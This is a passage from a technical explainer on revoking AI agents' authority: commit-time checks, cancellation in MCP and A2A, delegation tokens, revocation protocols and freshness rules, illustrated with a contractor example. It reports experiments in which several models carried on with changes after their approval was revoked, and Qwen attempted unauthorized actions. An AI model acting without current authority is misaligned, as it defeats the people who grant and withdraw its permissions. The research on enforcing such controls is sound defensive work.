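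Even a check at commit can go wrong if it examines each fact separately. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent trying to change a support ticket. Approval 3 covers version 7 of the ticket. After the ticket moves to version 8, someone grants approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. If the check tests separately for a live approval and a current version number, approval 3 passes the first test and the version number from approval 4 passes the second. The change then goes through even though no live approval covers version 8.

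Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorization, requires a single complete justification when an action takes effect. The justification consists of a live approval, the facts that approval depends on, any finished prerequisites, an exact match with the requested operation, and a valid route to that operation. Each part must be labeled with the justification it belongs to, so that nobody can combine parts left over from other justifications into a set that looks valid.

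Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, where an approval didn't cover what the agent executed. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product went beyond what was approved, for instance by running an approved command with different arguments. In the other five, the product still accepted an approval after something it depended on had changed. For instance, OpenClaw would run a script that a user had approved even after somebody had rewritten its contents.

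### Rechecking at the point of use

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure with files. One session of a coding agent reads a file and queues a write for approval. A second session gets its own approval and saves a newer version. Then a person approves the first write, and the system checks the user, the file, the operation and the permission. All four checks pass, so the old write replaces the newer version. Nobody revoked a permission, so a system that checks only for revocation would still allow the old write.

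Only one live run released such a write, and the overwrite happened in that run. Zhang and colleagues also compared two versions of the component that executes approved writes. In a controlled test, the version that didn't check the file's revision number let through all 160 conflicting writes. The version that compared the revision number with the one in the approval blocked all 160 and applied all 140 writes whose approval was current or renewed. An expiry time on approvals couldn't do this, because a short one can run out during a careful review and a long one leaves time for someone to edit the file before the approval expires. The comparison also has to happen in the same indivisible step as the write, or another session can save the file between the two.

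Zhang and colleagues use the term consumer-time validity for the general requirement that a component confirm a permission or stored data is still valid when it relies on it. The requirement also covers data that a system reuses after a failure. In a test of vLLM, a program that runs language models, one customer's cached prompt data loaded only partly. The system recorded the failure but still listed the missing part as available. In all ten runs, another customer's model then produced a well-formed tool call that named the first customer. The test didn't execute these calls, and they would do harm only at a service that relies on the name in the call rather than the authenticated session.

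### Telling the agent

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents stop by themselves when an approval ends. The instructions given to the five models allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the approval or one of its conditions changed. The model received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to look up the status. The table shows how often the model completed the task without authority when nothing else stopped it.

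| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's filters blocked some requests. The first column makes the models look worse than they were, since in 22 of the 36 cases none of their tools could have revealed the change. Notices worked for the stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 cases, while the others used it in half or fewer.

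But a notice has to arrive before the agent acts. Qwen often sent its write together with the preparatory step, so no notice could reach it in time. A gateway that checks authority in the same step as the write doesn't depend on a notice. In another test, three of the models fixed software bugs and then tried to publish the result after somebody had silently revoked their approval. All 12 attempts succeeded when approval wasn't checked at publication, and none did when it was. In 11 of the 12 cases with the check, the agent instead published to a test environment, for which it had separate permission.

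Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal the problem. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro revoked the approval just before the first change, and the official scorer still gave the unauthorized changes full credit.

### When the permission and the effect are in different systems

MasuGate can commit the check and the effect together because both are in one database. The construction company's permissions and its payments are usually in separate systems, and no local transaction covers both. Santos-Grueiro connects them with a reservation of authority instead of money. The approval service issues a permit for one exact operation, which works once and expires after a time τ. The payment system uses up the permit in the same step as the payment. If each system's clock is within ε of the true time, the payment happens at most

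τ + 2ε

after the approval service issued the permit. With a five-second permit and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, that is 5.2 seconds. A revocation during this time doesn't stop the payment, so the permit behaves like a short lease, and Santos-Grueiro compares the guarantee to weak stale-safety. Revoking at once would require permits that the approval service can cancel, or a commit that both systems coordinate. The extra work is small, at less than a millisecond on average for an operation that takes about 50.

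Queued operations need a check when they leave the queue. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) assigns a number, called an epoch, to an agent's current authority and increases it whenever that authority changes. If an order enters a queue under epoch 41 and the agent's trading limit shrinks before the order goes out, the current epoch is 42 and the gateway refuses the order. The same comparison could block the contractor's queued deposits after the authority for them is revoked. Shajari tested the method only in a simulated trading system, and notes that its strength depends on how the final step commits. If the gateway compares the numbers and then sends the order to a broker, the authority can still change while the order is in transit.

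All these methods fail if they can be bypassed. An administrator's script that edits the spending total directly, or an older tool that writes to the same tables, can invalidate a decision MasuGate has just made. Peng and Wu therefore limit their guarantee to systems in which every governed effect, and every change to the facts it depends on, goes through MasuGate or follows the same contracts.

An outside service can take part only if it offers something to attach the check to, such as a transaction, a lock, or a conditional write, which takes effect only if a stated version is still current. The company's translation firm probably offers none of these. It accepts text and sends back a translation, so the company's last chance to refuse is when its own gateway sends the text.

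For outside services that move money or stock, Peng and Wu outline a protocol that they have not built. The company would first reserve the budget and save a record of the intended payment with a unique identifier. It would then send the payment with that identifier, so that a retry can't pay twice. It would count the reserved money as spent if the payment went through, release it if the payment failed, and keep it reserved while the outcome is unknown. This would protect the budget, but the contractor's permission could still end while the payment is on its way to the provider.

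## Revoking delegated work that is already under way

Suppose the permission service has recorded the contractor's removal and every gateway now refuses the contractor's token. The job may still continue, because after an hour the orchestrating agent has started other agents, queued orders and sent text to an outside firm, so the job no longer depends on that token alone. The company has to find that work and block it wherever it could still take effect, without stopping agents that other people rely on.

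### What a revoked token leaves behind

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve, pass on or use authority after the agent that created it has gone. In the contractor's job, the carriers might look like this:

| Carrier | Example | Why it survives the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | the twenty workers, and any agents they have started | each has its own token |
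| Derived tokens | a token the payment provider issued in exchange for a worker's | the provider checks only its own token |
| Queued jobs | a deposit waiting in the payment queue | the gateway checked it on entry |
| Timers | a nightly request for new supplier quotes | the timer starts new work with no agent running |
| Reservations | $1,000 set aside for a deposit | a later step can turn it into a payment |
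| Accepted requests | text that the translation firm is working on | another company now controls the work |

Heartbeat-bound credentials stop workers whose parent has gone, but they don't stop work already in a queue. Timers are easy to overlook because they can add work to a queue that was empty when it was checked.

Zhu and Wang describe a shutdown that appears complete. The controller receives a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the original token and sees that the local process has ended. Although these observations are all accurate, a queue had already accepted a message, and a remote worker uses it to turn a reservation into a payment.

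### What cancellation means in MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A) both define a way to ask whoever is doing delegated work to stop, but neither guarantees that the work stops.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) client normally waits for a tool to finish. For long jobs, the server can instead return a task ID immediately, and the client checks the task's status periodically. The client can send a `tasks/cancel` request to stop the job, but MCP's *Tasks* extension only requires the server to acknowledge the request. The server decides whether and when to stop the work, so the task's status can stay at "working" after the acknowledgement and even end as "completed".

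*Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) reports that a cancellation request returned the state of the task in the November 2025 version but returns an empty reply in the July 2026 version. A program that used to read the result of a cancellation from the reply now has to ask for the status separately.

The extension also allows the client to stop tracking a task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. That is reasonable when an agent no longer needs a report, but a mistake after a revocation. Model Context Protocol's *2663 tasks extension* explains that the July version removed the command that lists tasks because many servers can't match tasks to callers. A client that has discarded the ID therefore can't find out how the task ended. The construction company's software should save every task ID and keep checking until the task reaches a final status.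 Even a "cancelled" status doesn't show what a tool did before it stopped, and a tool that was paying ten deposits may already have paid six.

With the Model Context Protocol (2026), a client cancels an ordinary tool call over HTTP by closing the response stream, and a call to a local server by sending a notification. Neither method cancels a task, which is designed to survive a lost connection. If the company only disconnects its orchestrating agent, long jobs running as tasks continue.

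The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* similarly says that the server attempts to cancel a task but that success "is not guaranteed", since the task may have finished or reached a stage where the server can't cancel it. If cancellation fails, the server returns an error, which can mean that the task completed, failed or was already cancelled. The company has to fetch the task to find out which.

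A2A clients also can't see the remote agent's tools, memory or plan. The protocol treats the agent as opaque and gives the client a task ID and a status (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The construction company therefore can't see whether the translation firm's agent has passed half the text to a subcontractor. Products built on A2A also differ in what they mean by cancellation. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* warns that a "canceled" status acknowledges the intent to cancel but doesn't prove that an active worker has stopped. Google Cloud's *Method* page for A2A cancellation tells developers to expect no more updates on the task, but updates would also stop if the agent kept working without reporting.

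Both protocols guarantee little about cancellation, for good reason. A server can't take back a payment just because the client cancels the task, and Zhu and Wang consider cooperative cancellation necessary for work that runs remotely. Cancelling is still worthwhile because a well-behaved server will often stop early, but the company shouldn't treat the server's reply as evidence that the work has stopped.

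### Tokens that agents can narrow by themselves

Derived tokens are easiest to control if a central server issues each one. Under OAuth's token exchange, an orchestrating agent asks the authorization server for a narrower token for each worker. Once the company revokes the contractor's access, the server can refuse to issue more. However, every handoff requires a network request.

Macaroons and Biscuits are token formats that let the holder restrict a token and pass it on without contacting the issuer.

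A Macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code that nobody can calculate without the key. The issuer has a secret key *K* and gives the orchestrating agent an identifier together with the code

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier).

Before passing the token to a worker, the orchestrating agent adds a condition *c*₁, such as "only deposits under $1,000", and calculates

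*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁).

The worker receives *c*₁, *s*₁ and the identifier, but not *s*₀. It can add another condition in the same way. It can't remove *c*₁, because that would require *s*₀, which nobody can compute from *s*₁. A gateway that knows *K* recalculates the whole chain, compares the result with the code in the token and checks every condition.

Biscuits use public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs a first block that states the rights, and each holder can add a block of restrictions, signed with a one-time key that came with the token. A gateway needs only the issuer's public key to verify every block. This suits gateways at other companies, because verifying a Macaroon requires its secret key, which would also let them create new tokens.

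These formats make delegation fast, but the issuer doesn't know how many copies of a token exist or who holds them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved". If a user revokes the main agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to pass the revocation down a chain of offline tokens, and other agents may already have delegated some of those tokens further.

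Every Macaroon derived from the contractor's contains the same identifier, so a gateway that has this identifier on a list of revoked tokens can refuse all of them, and nobody has to track down the workers. Getting the list to every gateway is harder, as it is for any token that gateways verify by themselves. When several companies are involved, they also have to agree on who sends the list and who must obey it.

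South points to several partial remedies. One is the Shared Signals Framework, though receivers may ignore its events. Another is OpenID Provider Commands, which let an identity provider send a service a verifiable instruction, such as "Unauthorize" to end a user's session. Because neither can guarantee timely revocation everywhere, South also recommends limiting how many operations each credential allows. An expiry time works offline as well.

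South also distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing the agent. A revoked agent may still be registered with other services that trust it, and someone could reactivate it. The company should therefore delete the agent's identity, remove it from access lists, and transfer or shut down whatever it owns, which for the contractor's agents includes the nightly timer.

### Closing every path from one source of authority

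Zhu and Wang propose a six-step protocol for establishing that nothing can still take effect under a particular source of authority, which they call a root. In the example, the root is the company's grant to the contractor. The protocol does not interfere with other people's work.

1. **Retire the authority at its root.** A ledger ends the current epoch of the contractor's grant, and from then on nobody can issue, delegate or widen authority under it. The same transaction fixes a list of every system the contractor's work could have reached and a list of the messages sent between those systems under the grant.
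2. **Find the work that depends on it.** Each carrier has a record of the authority it is using. The protocol selects those that use the contractor's grant.
3. **Place a fence wherever effects commit.** The payment system, for example, starts refusing any payment that relies on the retired epoch.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message needs one final record, which shows that a listed system accepted it, that a fence refused it, or that it expired.
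5. **Collect a signed report from each system.** The report covers the system's fence, its unfinished work, and the messages it has sent and received.
6. **Combine the reports into a verdict.** The verdict is stopped, not stopped or unknown.

The first step doesn't stop agents that already hold authority, so a deposit can still go through before the payment system installs its fence. The protocol can't prevent such payments, but it requires a receipt for each one. The payment system records the fence and the payments in one local order, which shows whether each payment came before or after the fence without comparing clocks in different systems.

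Message accounting deals with an error that separate reports can't reveal. Suppose the document store reports that its outgoing queue is empty, and then sends a drawing to the translation gateway. The gateway reports that its incoming queue is empty, and then receives the drawing. Both reports were correct when the systems made them, but together they suggest that no work was left. Zhu and Wang require

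messages sent = messages on the frozen list = messages with a final record.

The comparison uses each message's identifier, not just the totals. Otherwise a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out.

If any report shows live work, the verdict is "not stopped", even if other reports are missing. If the reports show no live work but some evidence is missing, the verdict is "unknown", and waiting longer never changes it to "stopped". Zhu and Wang prove that nobody can always tell correctly whether work has stopped in a system that neither reveals its unfinished work nor enforces a fence. If the translation firm is such a system, the verdict on the whole job stays "unknown". The company can still use the payment system's report to decide whether deposits have stopped.

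Even when every system cooperates, "stopped" covers only the systems on the list. It doesn't undo earlier effects, so the company still has to ask for refunds of deposits sent before the fence. "Stopped" does cover more than receipts from gateways (stage C4 of the six stages of a revocation), because it also includes queues, timers and messages between systems.

#### Tests with a late effect

Zhu and Wang tested their implementation on 17 cases. In seven, a worker had already scheduled an effect when the intervention came, and it tried to carry it out afterward. In the cancellation tests, the worker acknowledged the cancellation before making this attempt.

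| Intervention | Runs | What happened to the late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | accepted in both |
| Root retired, no fence | 1 | accepted |
| Root retired, fence in place | 2 | refused in both |
| Root retired, fence in place, system restarted | 1 | refused |
| Root retired, fence in place, second process with old data | 1 | refused |

The comparison shows that the fence stopped the effect, since retiring the root alone didn't. In another case, one effect was still outstanding when the root was retired, and a second came through before the fence was in place. The system reached the "stopped" state only after it had a receipt for each. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 altered records, including ones whose digests had been recalculated to match.

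These tests ran on a local system without real providers. The effects were harmless ledger entries, with no network requests or payments. The small number of runs matters little, because the ledger's rules determine the outcome each time. Whether payment providers and other outside services can supply what the protocol needs remains untested. According to Zhu and Wang, MCP and A2A task states, OAuth revocation and queue receipts each provide only part of it.

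### Revoking too much

A company in a hurry might stop every agent that received authority through the contractor. This protects the company's money, but it can stop agents that also work for somebody else. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) defines which agents should lose their authority when someone withdraws a delegation.

Suppose the company authorizes the contractor's orchestrating agent *A* and its own estimating agent *B*. Both delegate to a shared pricing agent *C*, which delegates catalogue searches to *D*:

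company → *A* → *C* → *D*

company → *B* → *C*

If *A* withdraws its delegation to *C*, then *C* still has authority through *B*, and so does *D*. Neither should stop. Write *G* for the whole graph and reach(*G*) for the agents that a path of delegations connects to the company. When someone withdraws a set of delegations *R*, the agents that should lose their authority are

*T* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *R*).

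These are the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it. The table compares this rule with a cascade, which stops the agent at the end of the withdrawn delegation and everything below it.

| Delegation withdrawn | Agents that should stop | Agents a cascade stops |
|---|---|---|
| *A* → *C* | none | *C*, *D* |
| company → *A* | *A* | *A*, *C*, *D* |
| *A* → *C* and *B* → *C* | *C*, *D* | *C*, *D* |

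Software that treats each withdrawal separately can get the last row wrong. Withdrawing either *A* → *C* or *B* → *C* alone stops no agent. If the software calculates both results from the original graph and combines them, *C* and *D* keep working without any authority. It has to remove both delegations before calculating, or at least remove the first before it considers the second.

A cascade can also stop too few agents. If the translation firm runs *D* and the company's software can follow delegations only among its own agents, a withdrawal that should stop both *C* and *D* stops only *C*.

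Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the rule on records from LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent was shared, meaning that it received authority from more than one other agent. A cascade would have stopped 320 shared agents, and the rule kept all of them working. That total includes repeated runs, so there were far fewer distinct situations. The workflows also weren't a sample of what companies use, so the test doesn't show how common shared agents are in practice. In randomly generated graphs, a cascade stopped too many agents for 63.5 to 100 percent of the delegations tested, depending on how the researchers chose those delegations.

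The formula assumes that any single path is enough. If *C* needs approval from both *A* and *B*, it should stop when either withdraws. VERA also relies on other systems to deliver revocations, so its answer is exact only for the revocations a gateway has already received.

Even when *C* keeps its authority, it shouldn't automatically continue the contractor's work. Suppose *C* has prepared a deposit for the contractor and still has authority from *B* to prepare bids. If *C* carries on, it sends the deposit under authority that nobody gave for that purpose. Zhu and Wang therefore require a new decision before any unfinished operation can move to a second source of authority, and the move happens in one indivisible step. The second source must be current, sufficient without the contractor's grant, and cover the same operation with no wider effects. In their test, an operation moved to a second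 source, and the system accepted its effect under the new authority. *C* can go on preparing bids for *B*, but the contractor's deposit stops unless *B*'s authority also covers it.

### An agent's memory as an old copy

An agent may also keep its own notes on who is allowed to do what. These go out of date like any other copy, so a note that is correct now can lead to a wrong answer after the next revocation.

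*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two situations in which an agent may export data. In the first, its permission comes only through its manager's agent. In the second, the organisation has also authorized it directly. When the organisation revokes the manager's grant, the agent loses its permission in the first situation and keeps it in the second. A note saying "may export data" is true in both before the revocation, so nobody can tell from the note whether the agent still has permission afterwards.

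The number of such hidden differences grows quickly. Imagine that the company authorizes worker 1, worker 1 authorizes worker 2, and so on up to worker *N*. Now add grants that skip ahead in the chain, for instance from the company directly to worker 5. These don't change who has access today, but each one matters if someone revokes the other grants to the same worker. There are

*N*(*N* − 1) / 2

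possible extra grants, so at least 2 to that power of situations look the same today and can require different answers later. For twenty workers, that means 190 yes-or-no facts for each right. A database can store them in 24 bytes, but an agent's summary of who currently has access leaves them out.

Choi and colleagues tested whether two openly available language models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, could maintain this information. The models read permission changes in eight batches and updated a memory of limited size after each. They then received notice of another revocation and had to allow or deny an action. The tests came in matched pairs with opposite correct answers, and a model had to get both right.

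| Information available to the model | Qwen3.6, correct pairs | Gemma 4, correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ledger | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |
| Full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| Its own memory | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |

The memory limit doesn't explain the gap, since the exact ledger would have fitted within it. However, the models were told that the ledger was complete and that the memory might have omissions, which may have affected their answers. Models also made mistakes when their notes were good. In the tests with expiring permissions, Gemma's memories passed all of the researchers' checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

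GPT-5.6, a stronger model, got 30 of 32 pairs right when given the full history and none when given only a short summary. The summary left out the grant, so it was identical for both members of each pair, and no model could have answered both correctly.

The safest course is to let the agent consult its notes, but the gateway shouldn't use them to decide what to allow. In 128 tests where the system followed Qwen's proposals, the model attempted eight unauthorized actions, and all eight took effect. In another 128, a gate checked each proposal against the exact ledger and blocked all the unauthorized actions, of which there were again eight. The gate didn't improve the model's judgement. Choi and colleagues didn't test what happens when the gate's ledger is out of date.

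A related risk is that approvals an agent's software saves between sessions can stay in force after the circumstances that justified them have changed (*When Consent Outlives Context*, 2026).

### What the agents have already read

The company can stop the contractor's agents from reading more bid prices, but they have already read some, and no revocation can make an agent or a recipient unlearn what it has read. Zhu and Wang exclude the "erasure of information already observed" from their protocol's guarantees.

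The prices may remain in the text an agent is working with, in its saved notes, in drafts and in messages to other agents. The company can delete the copies it controls, end the sessions that contain them and start new agents without the old conversations. Deleting the price list doesn't delete summaries of it, so to find those copies the company needs a record of which documents went into each result. It can only ask the translation firm and the contractor to delete their copies, and may be unable to check that they did.

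Whether the company may keep using a derived result depends on why access ended. If the company owns the prices and has removed the contractor, its own staff can still use a summary that the contractor's agents prepared. The gateway only has to keep the summary from the contractor, by checking whether each recipient may currently read the summary's sources. If a supplier has withdrawn all permission to use its prices, the company may also have to discard results derived from them. The withdrawal clearly covers a table that copies the prices, but somebody has to decide whether it also covers a bid total calculated from 300 prices, which reveals little about any one of them.

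Some information that an agent has read loses its value once the company changes it. The company can replace a password or revise its profit margin before submitting the bid, but it can't do the same for a building's drawings or an employee's medical record. For those, it has to limit what agents read in the first place, for example by giving each worker only the drawings its task requires instead of the whole project folder.

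## Choosing a freshness rule for each kind of action

The construction company's agents take actions that need different freshness rules, so it makes sense to set one for each kind of action. An agent can read an old drawing using permissions that are a few seconds old, but it needs a fresh permission check just before paying an invoice.

### What the choice depends on

The company should first ask whether it can undo the effect. It can restore an overwritten price list from a backup, and a supplier may return a deposit, but nobody can take back a text that the translation firm has already read. If no later correction will help, it is worth waiting longer to prevent the mistake.

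The possible damage also depends on how much harm one stale operation can do and how many the fleet can complete before the revocation arrives. A single extra payment may do more harm than a thousand extra reads. The company can estimate the number of stale operations by adding up the limits on residual operations across all its workers.

Tasks vary just as widely in how much delay they can tolerate. A person waiting for search results notices a half-second delay, but an invoice due in thirty days can wait an hour.

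The choice of rule also depends on the tool. If the tool has a fence that receives revocations promptly, the gateway can use a looser check. A conditional write tests only its stated condition, so it protects less than it seems to. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), a design for approving agents' actions in advance, uses a write that Azure's file storage accepts only if no file of that name exists. This stops a retry from overwriting a file, but the write still succeeds after a revocation.

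A rough calculation brings most of this together. Let *r* be the number of revocations a year that catch work in progress, *N* the stale operations a stricter rule would prevent each time, *h* the harm each one does, and *C* the yearly cost of the stricter rule in delays and outages. The stricter rule is worth having if

*r* × *N* × *h* > *C*.

If the company revokes access because somebody has taken control of an agent, *h* should be the harm of the worst operation the permission allows, not the average.

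### By type of work, by action or by agent

Parakhin assigns immediate invalidation to financial operations, leases to bulk updates of customer records, periodic checks to analytics, and operation budgets to high-speed API calls.

The choice of leases for bulk updates fits poorly with Parakhin's own simulation, in which a fast agent copying customer records made far fewer residual operations under a budget than under a lease. Parakhin also concludes that agents making more than about 10 calls a second should not hold credentials limited only by time. Leases therefore suit bulk updates only if the agents are slow.

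The choice for financial operations has a different weakness, because a payment gateway that misses the invalidation message would keep paying.

Classifying by type of work is also awkward because one worker may read drawings and pay deposits in the same job. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, classify each action instead. Their design is for agents that manage computer infrastructure, and the agents hold no credentials of their own. An agent proposes a change, and the system adds up weighted scores for how much the change affects, what extra privileges it needs, how sensitive the data is, how hard the change is to reverse, and how uncertain the evidence is. The total, together with company policy and local law, determines a level:

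| Level | Example | What the system requires |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | diagnostic query | the agent can only read |
| L1 | restarting services in a batch | the agent drafts the change and a person submits it |
| L2 | restarting a service that stores no data | an automatic policy check |
| L3 | adding servers, or returning to an earlier software version | a vote by several automated validators |
| L4 | changing a firewall, exporting logs | the same vote, plus signatures from people |
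| L5 | deleting audit logs | agents may never do this |

An approved action receives a signed certificate that includes the current revocation epoch, a number that rises when the company withdraws authority. A broker, which holds the credentials, compares that number with the latest epoch just before it acts. If the broker can't refresh its revocation data, it refuses all L3 and L4 actions.

This approach depends on correct scores. He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 proposed actions, five times each, on a single workstation with simulated targets. It chose the same approval path as human experts in 96.8 percent of cases. He and Yu adjust the weights to favour the stricter level when evidence is uncertain. The construction company could avoid many scoring errors by fixing a level for each tool, so that every payment gets the payment rule however the agent describes it.

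Microsoft's newest controls, which Abdo (2026) announced on 19 October in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, adjust an agent's access according to its behaviour. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes how they work. Microsoft limits an agent's permissions to its assignment and the time the assignment needs, and never lets them exceed those of the employee responsible for the agent. It continually assesses the agent's risk, using the agent's activity and signals from devices, data, networks and cloud services. As the risk rises, a company can restrict the agent to reading data, require a person's approval for important actions, or isolate or stop the agent.

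These controls can respond to a change that a fixed level for each action would miss, such as when an agent has just read a document with hidden instructions. But leaving read access in place isn't always safe. If the contractor's agents can still read new bid prices, the company has not prevented the harm it fears most.

A risk score also doesn't block an agent by itself. Microsoft warns in its documentation that a system can record an agent as high-risk and still issue it new tokens, unless the company adds a policy that blocks high-risk agents. Even with that policy, the narrower permissions still have to reach every gateway, like any other revocation. The company could therefore set the minimum rule by the action and use the agent's risk only to make that rule stricter.

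### Checking early or at the last moment

He and Yu check for revocations at the last moment, whereas Wang tries to leave as little work as possible for that moment. ZeroGate works in four steps:

1. The agent's software fixes the exact action, including the destination and the content of the file it will send.
2. An approval service reviews this action and signs a pass for it. The pass works once and expires soon, after five minutes in Wang's tests.
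3. When it is time to act, a gate reconstructs the action from the outgoing request and compares it with the pass. In one database transaction, it marks the pass as used and records the decision.
4. The agent's software sends the request.

Wang tested this with 4,800 file uploads to Azure, half of them with passes prepared in advance. For uploads with prepared passes, 95 percent of the final checks finished within 10 to 11 milliseconds, depending on how many uploads ran at once. When the review happened at the last step, 95 percent of the checks finished within 25 to 334 milliseconds.

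However, the whole process took longer with prepared passes, averaging 4.3 seconds instead of 0.05 when uploads ran one at a time. This was mostly because each pass had to wait while the system prepared the rest of the batch. Early approval therefore helps only when the job has to wait anyway, as with an invoice scheduled for Friday. It doesn't help an agent that chooses each call after seeing the last result, because nobody can approve an exact action before the agent has chosen it.

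ZeroGate's gate compares the pass with a locally stored version of the permissions, and its main weakness is that nothing updates that version when somebody revokes access elsewhere. Wang acknowledges this limit. If each of the contractor's twenty workers holds a pass for one payment, the fleet can make twenty payments in the five minutes after the revocation.

Measurements by He and Yu suggest there is little reason to skip the last-moment check. In their prototype, the vote by several validators typically took 185 milliseconds, while the broker's final check took 0.15 milliseconds. New revocation epochs reached the brokers within 12.4 milliseconds in 95 percent of cases, though greater distances would make this slower. The slow part is deciding whether an action is sensible, and the company can do that in advance. Comparing epochs at the end then adds almost no delay, provided the broker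 can also detect when its own data is too old.

A drawback of epochs is that raising the epoch number invalidates every unused certificate issued under the old one. If all of the company's projects shared one epoch, removing one contractor would force properly authorized agents on every project to get new approvals. Giving each contractor a separate epoch avoids this.

### When the gateway cannot read current permissions

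A gateway that fails closed protects the company even if somebody causes the outage on purpose. If the gateway let everything through whenever it lost contact with the permission service, an attacker could keep revoked access by blocking that connection. Programmers can also create this weakness by accident, and Wang warns that a fail-open fallback hidden in ordinary retry code defeats the purpose of the check. For emergency access, Wang recommends separate authentication, a limited scope and a record of each use.

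The case for failing open is that nearly all the agents stopped by an outage still have valid permissions. If one agent in a hundred has lost its access, a gateway that fails closed stops 99 authorized agents to stop that one. During Google's three-hour outage in June 2025, a company whose gateways depended on the affected services could have missed a bid deadline and lost the contract. Stopping work halfway can also do harm. If a worker is stopped after placing a new order for steel but before cancelling the old one, the company is left with two orders.

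Failing closed can make an outage worse. In He and Yu's design, adding servers and rolling back software are both L3 actions, so a broker that has lost contact with the revocation service refuses two of the most useful repairs. He and Yu accept that outages may force operators to bypass the normal rules, but they would rather send emergency actions through the same system, with narrow permissions, short-lived certificates and a review afterwards. That works only if enough of the system is still running to issue a certificate.

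A company can also choose a rule between these extremes. The gateway can treat the last known permissions as a lease, using them for a fixed time and then refusing requests. The company could allow a minute for old drawings and no time for payments. He and Yu likewise require a maximum age for stored revocation data. Their broker also records the epoch behind every decision, so the company can find and review the actions that relied on old data.

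The wording of the gateway's refusal also matters, because an agent that receives a plain "no" may abandon the job or try another tool even though its permission is still valid. Wang's gate can answer "execute", "deny" or "review", where "review" means that fresh evidence or another decision is needed. A similar answer during an outage would let the agent save its work and try again later. The gateways should spread out these retries, because a whole fleet returning at once could overload the permission service again.

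### Four actions in the contractor's job

The figures below are for the contractor's twenty workers and rest on these assumptions:

- The gateway limits each worker to 10 reads a second.
- An ordinary check takes 3 milliseconds and uses permissions at most 5 seconds old.
- A check against the newest permissions takes 100 milliseconds, because the leader is on another continent.
- Each invoice is for $1,000, and paying it takes one second.
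- Each worker sends the translation firm one text at a time, and each translation takes 10 seconds.

| Action | Rule | Possible after a revocation | Added delay | If current permissions are unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an old document | ordinary check with the stored token | 5 seconds; 50 reads per worker, 1,000 in all | none | continue for one minute, then refuse |
| Reading a document changed a moment ago | check at least as fresh as the new token | nothing if the removal came before the edit; otherwise 5 seconds | none to 0.1 seconds | offer the previous version |
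| Paying an invoice | check against the newest permissions, then a single-use permit | just over 5 seconds; one payment in all | 0.1 seconds, plus up to 21 seconds in a queue | refuse |
| Calling the translation firm | check against the newest permissions at the company's gateway | about 0.1 seconds; one text per worker, 20 in all | 0.1 seconds | refuse confidential texts |

For old documents, the speed limit matters as much as the check. Without it, twenty workers each reading 100 drawings a second could copy 10,000 in five seconds, perhaps the entire project folder. The drawback is that a script that reads 200 drawings would need 20 seconds instead of 2. The one-minute grace period raises the possible number of stale reads from 50 to 650 per worker, so the company shouldn't use it for confidential drawings.

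Checking a document that has just changed takes longer only if the nearest replica hasn't caught up to the document's token. If that replica has lost its connection, the document store can serve the previous version, whose older token the replica can satisfy. Healthy agents can then continue with slightly old prices, as long as the store labels the version it serves.

#### Paying the invoice

The company's permissions and payments are in separate systems, so it can't get policy-state serializability from a single transaction. It instead uses Santos-Grueiro's single-use permits, each of which covers one invoice and expires after five seconds.

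The limit of one payment holds only if the project has at most one permit outstanding at any time. If each worker could hold one, the fleet could still pay $20,000 after the revocation. With a single permit, the workers have to take turns, so the last of twenty invoices waits about 21 seconds, which hardly matters for invoices due in thirty days.

The permit should name the invoice instead of the agent's request. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the details, splitting the request or switching to another tool. The new attempt may then carry a different request identifier, so the payment system would not recognise it as a repeat. If the system counts every payment towards the invoice's total, it can refuse the second attempt in each of these cases.

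#### Calling the translation firm

The translation firm offers no revocation feed and doesn't accept the company's permits. If each worker held a token that lasted ten minutes, a revoked worker could send up to 60 more texts, and the whole fleet 1,200. The company can prevent most of this by keeping the firm's credential at its own gateway and checking permissions before sending each text. Only a text that passed its check just before the revocation can still go out. The check adds a tenth of a second, which makes a ten-second translation one percent slower.

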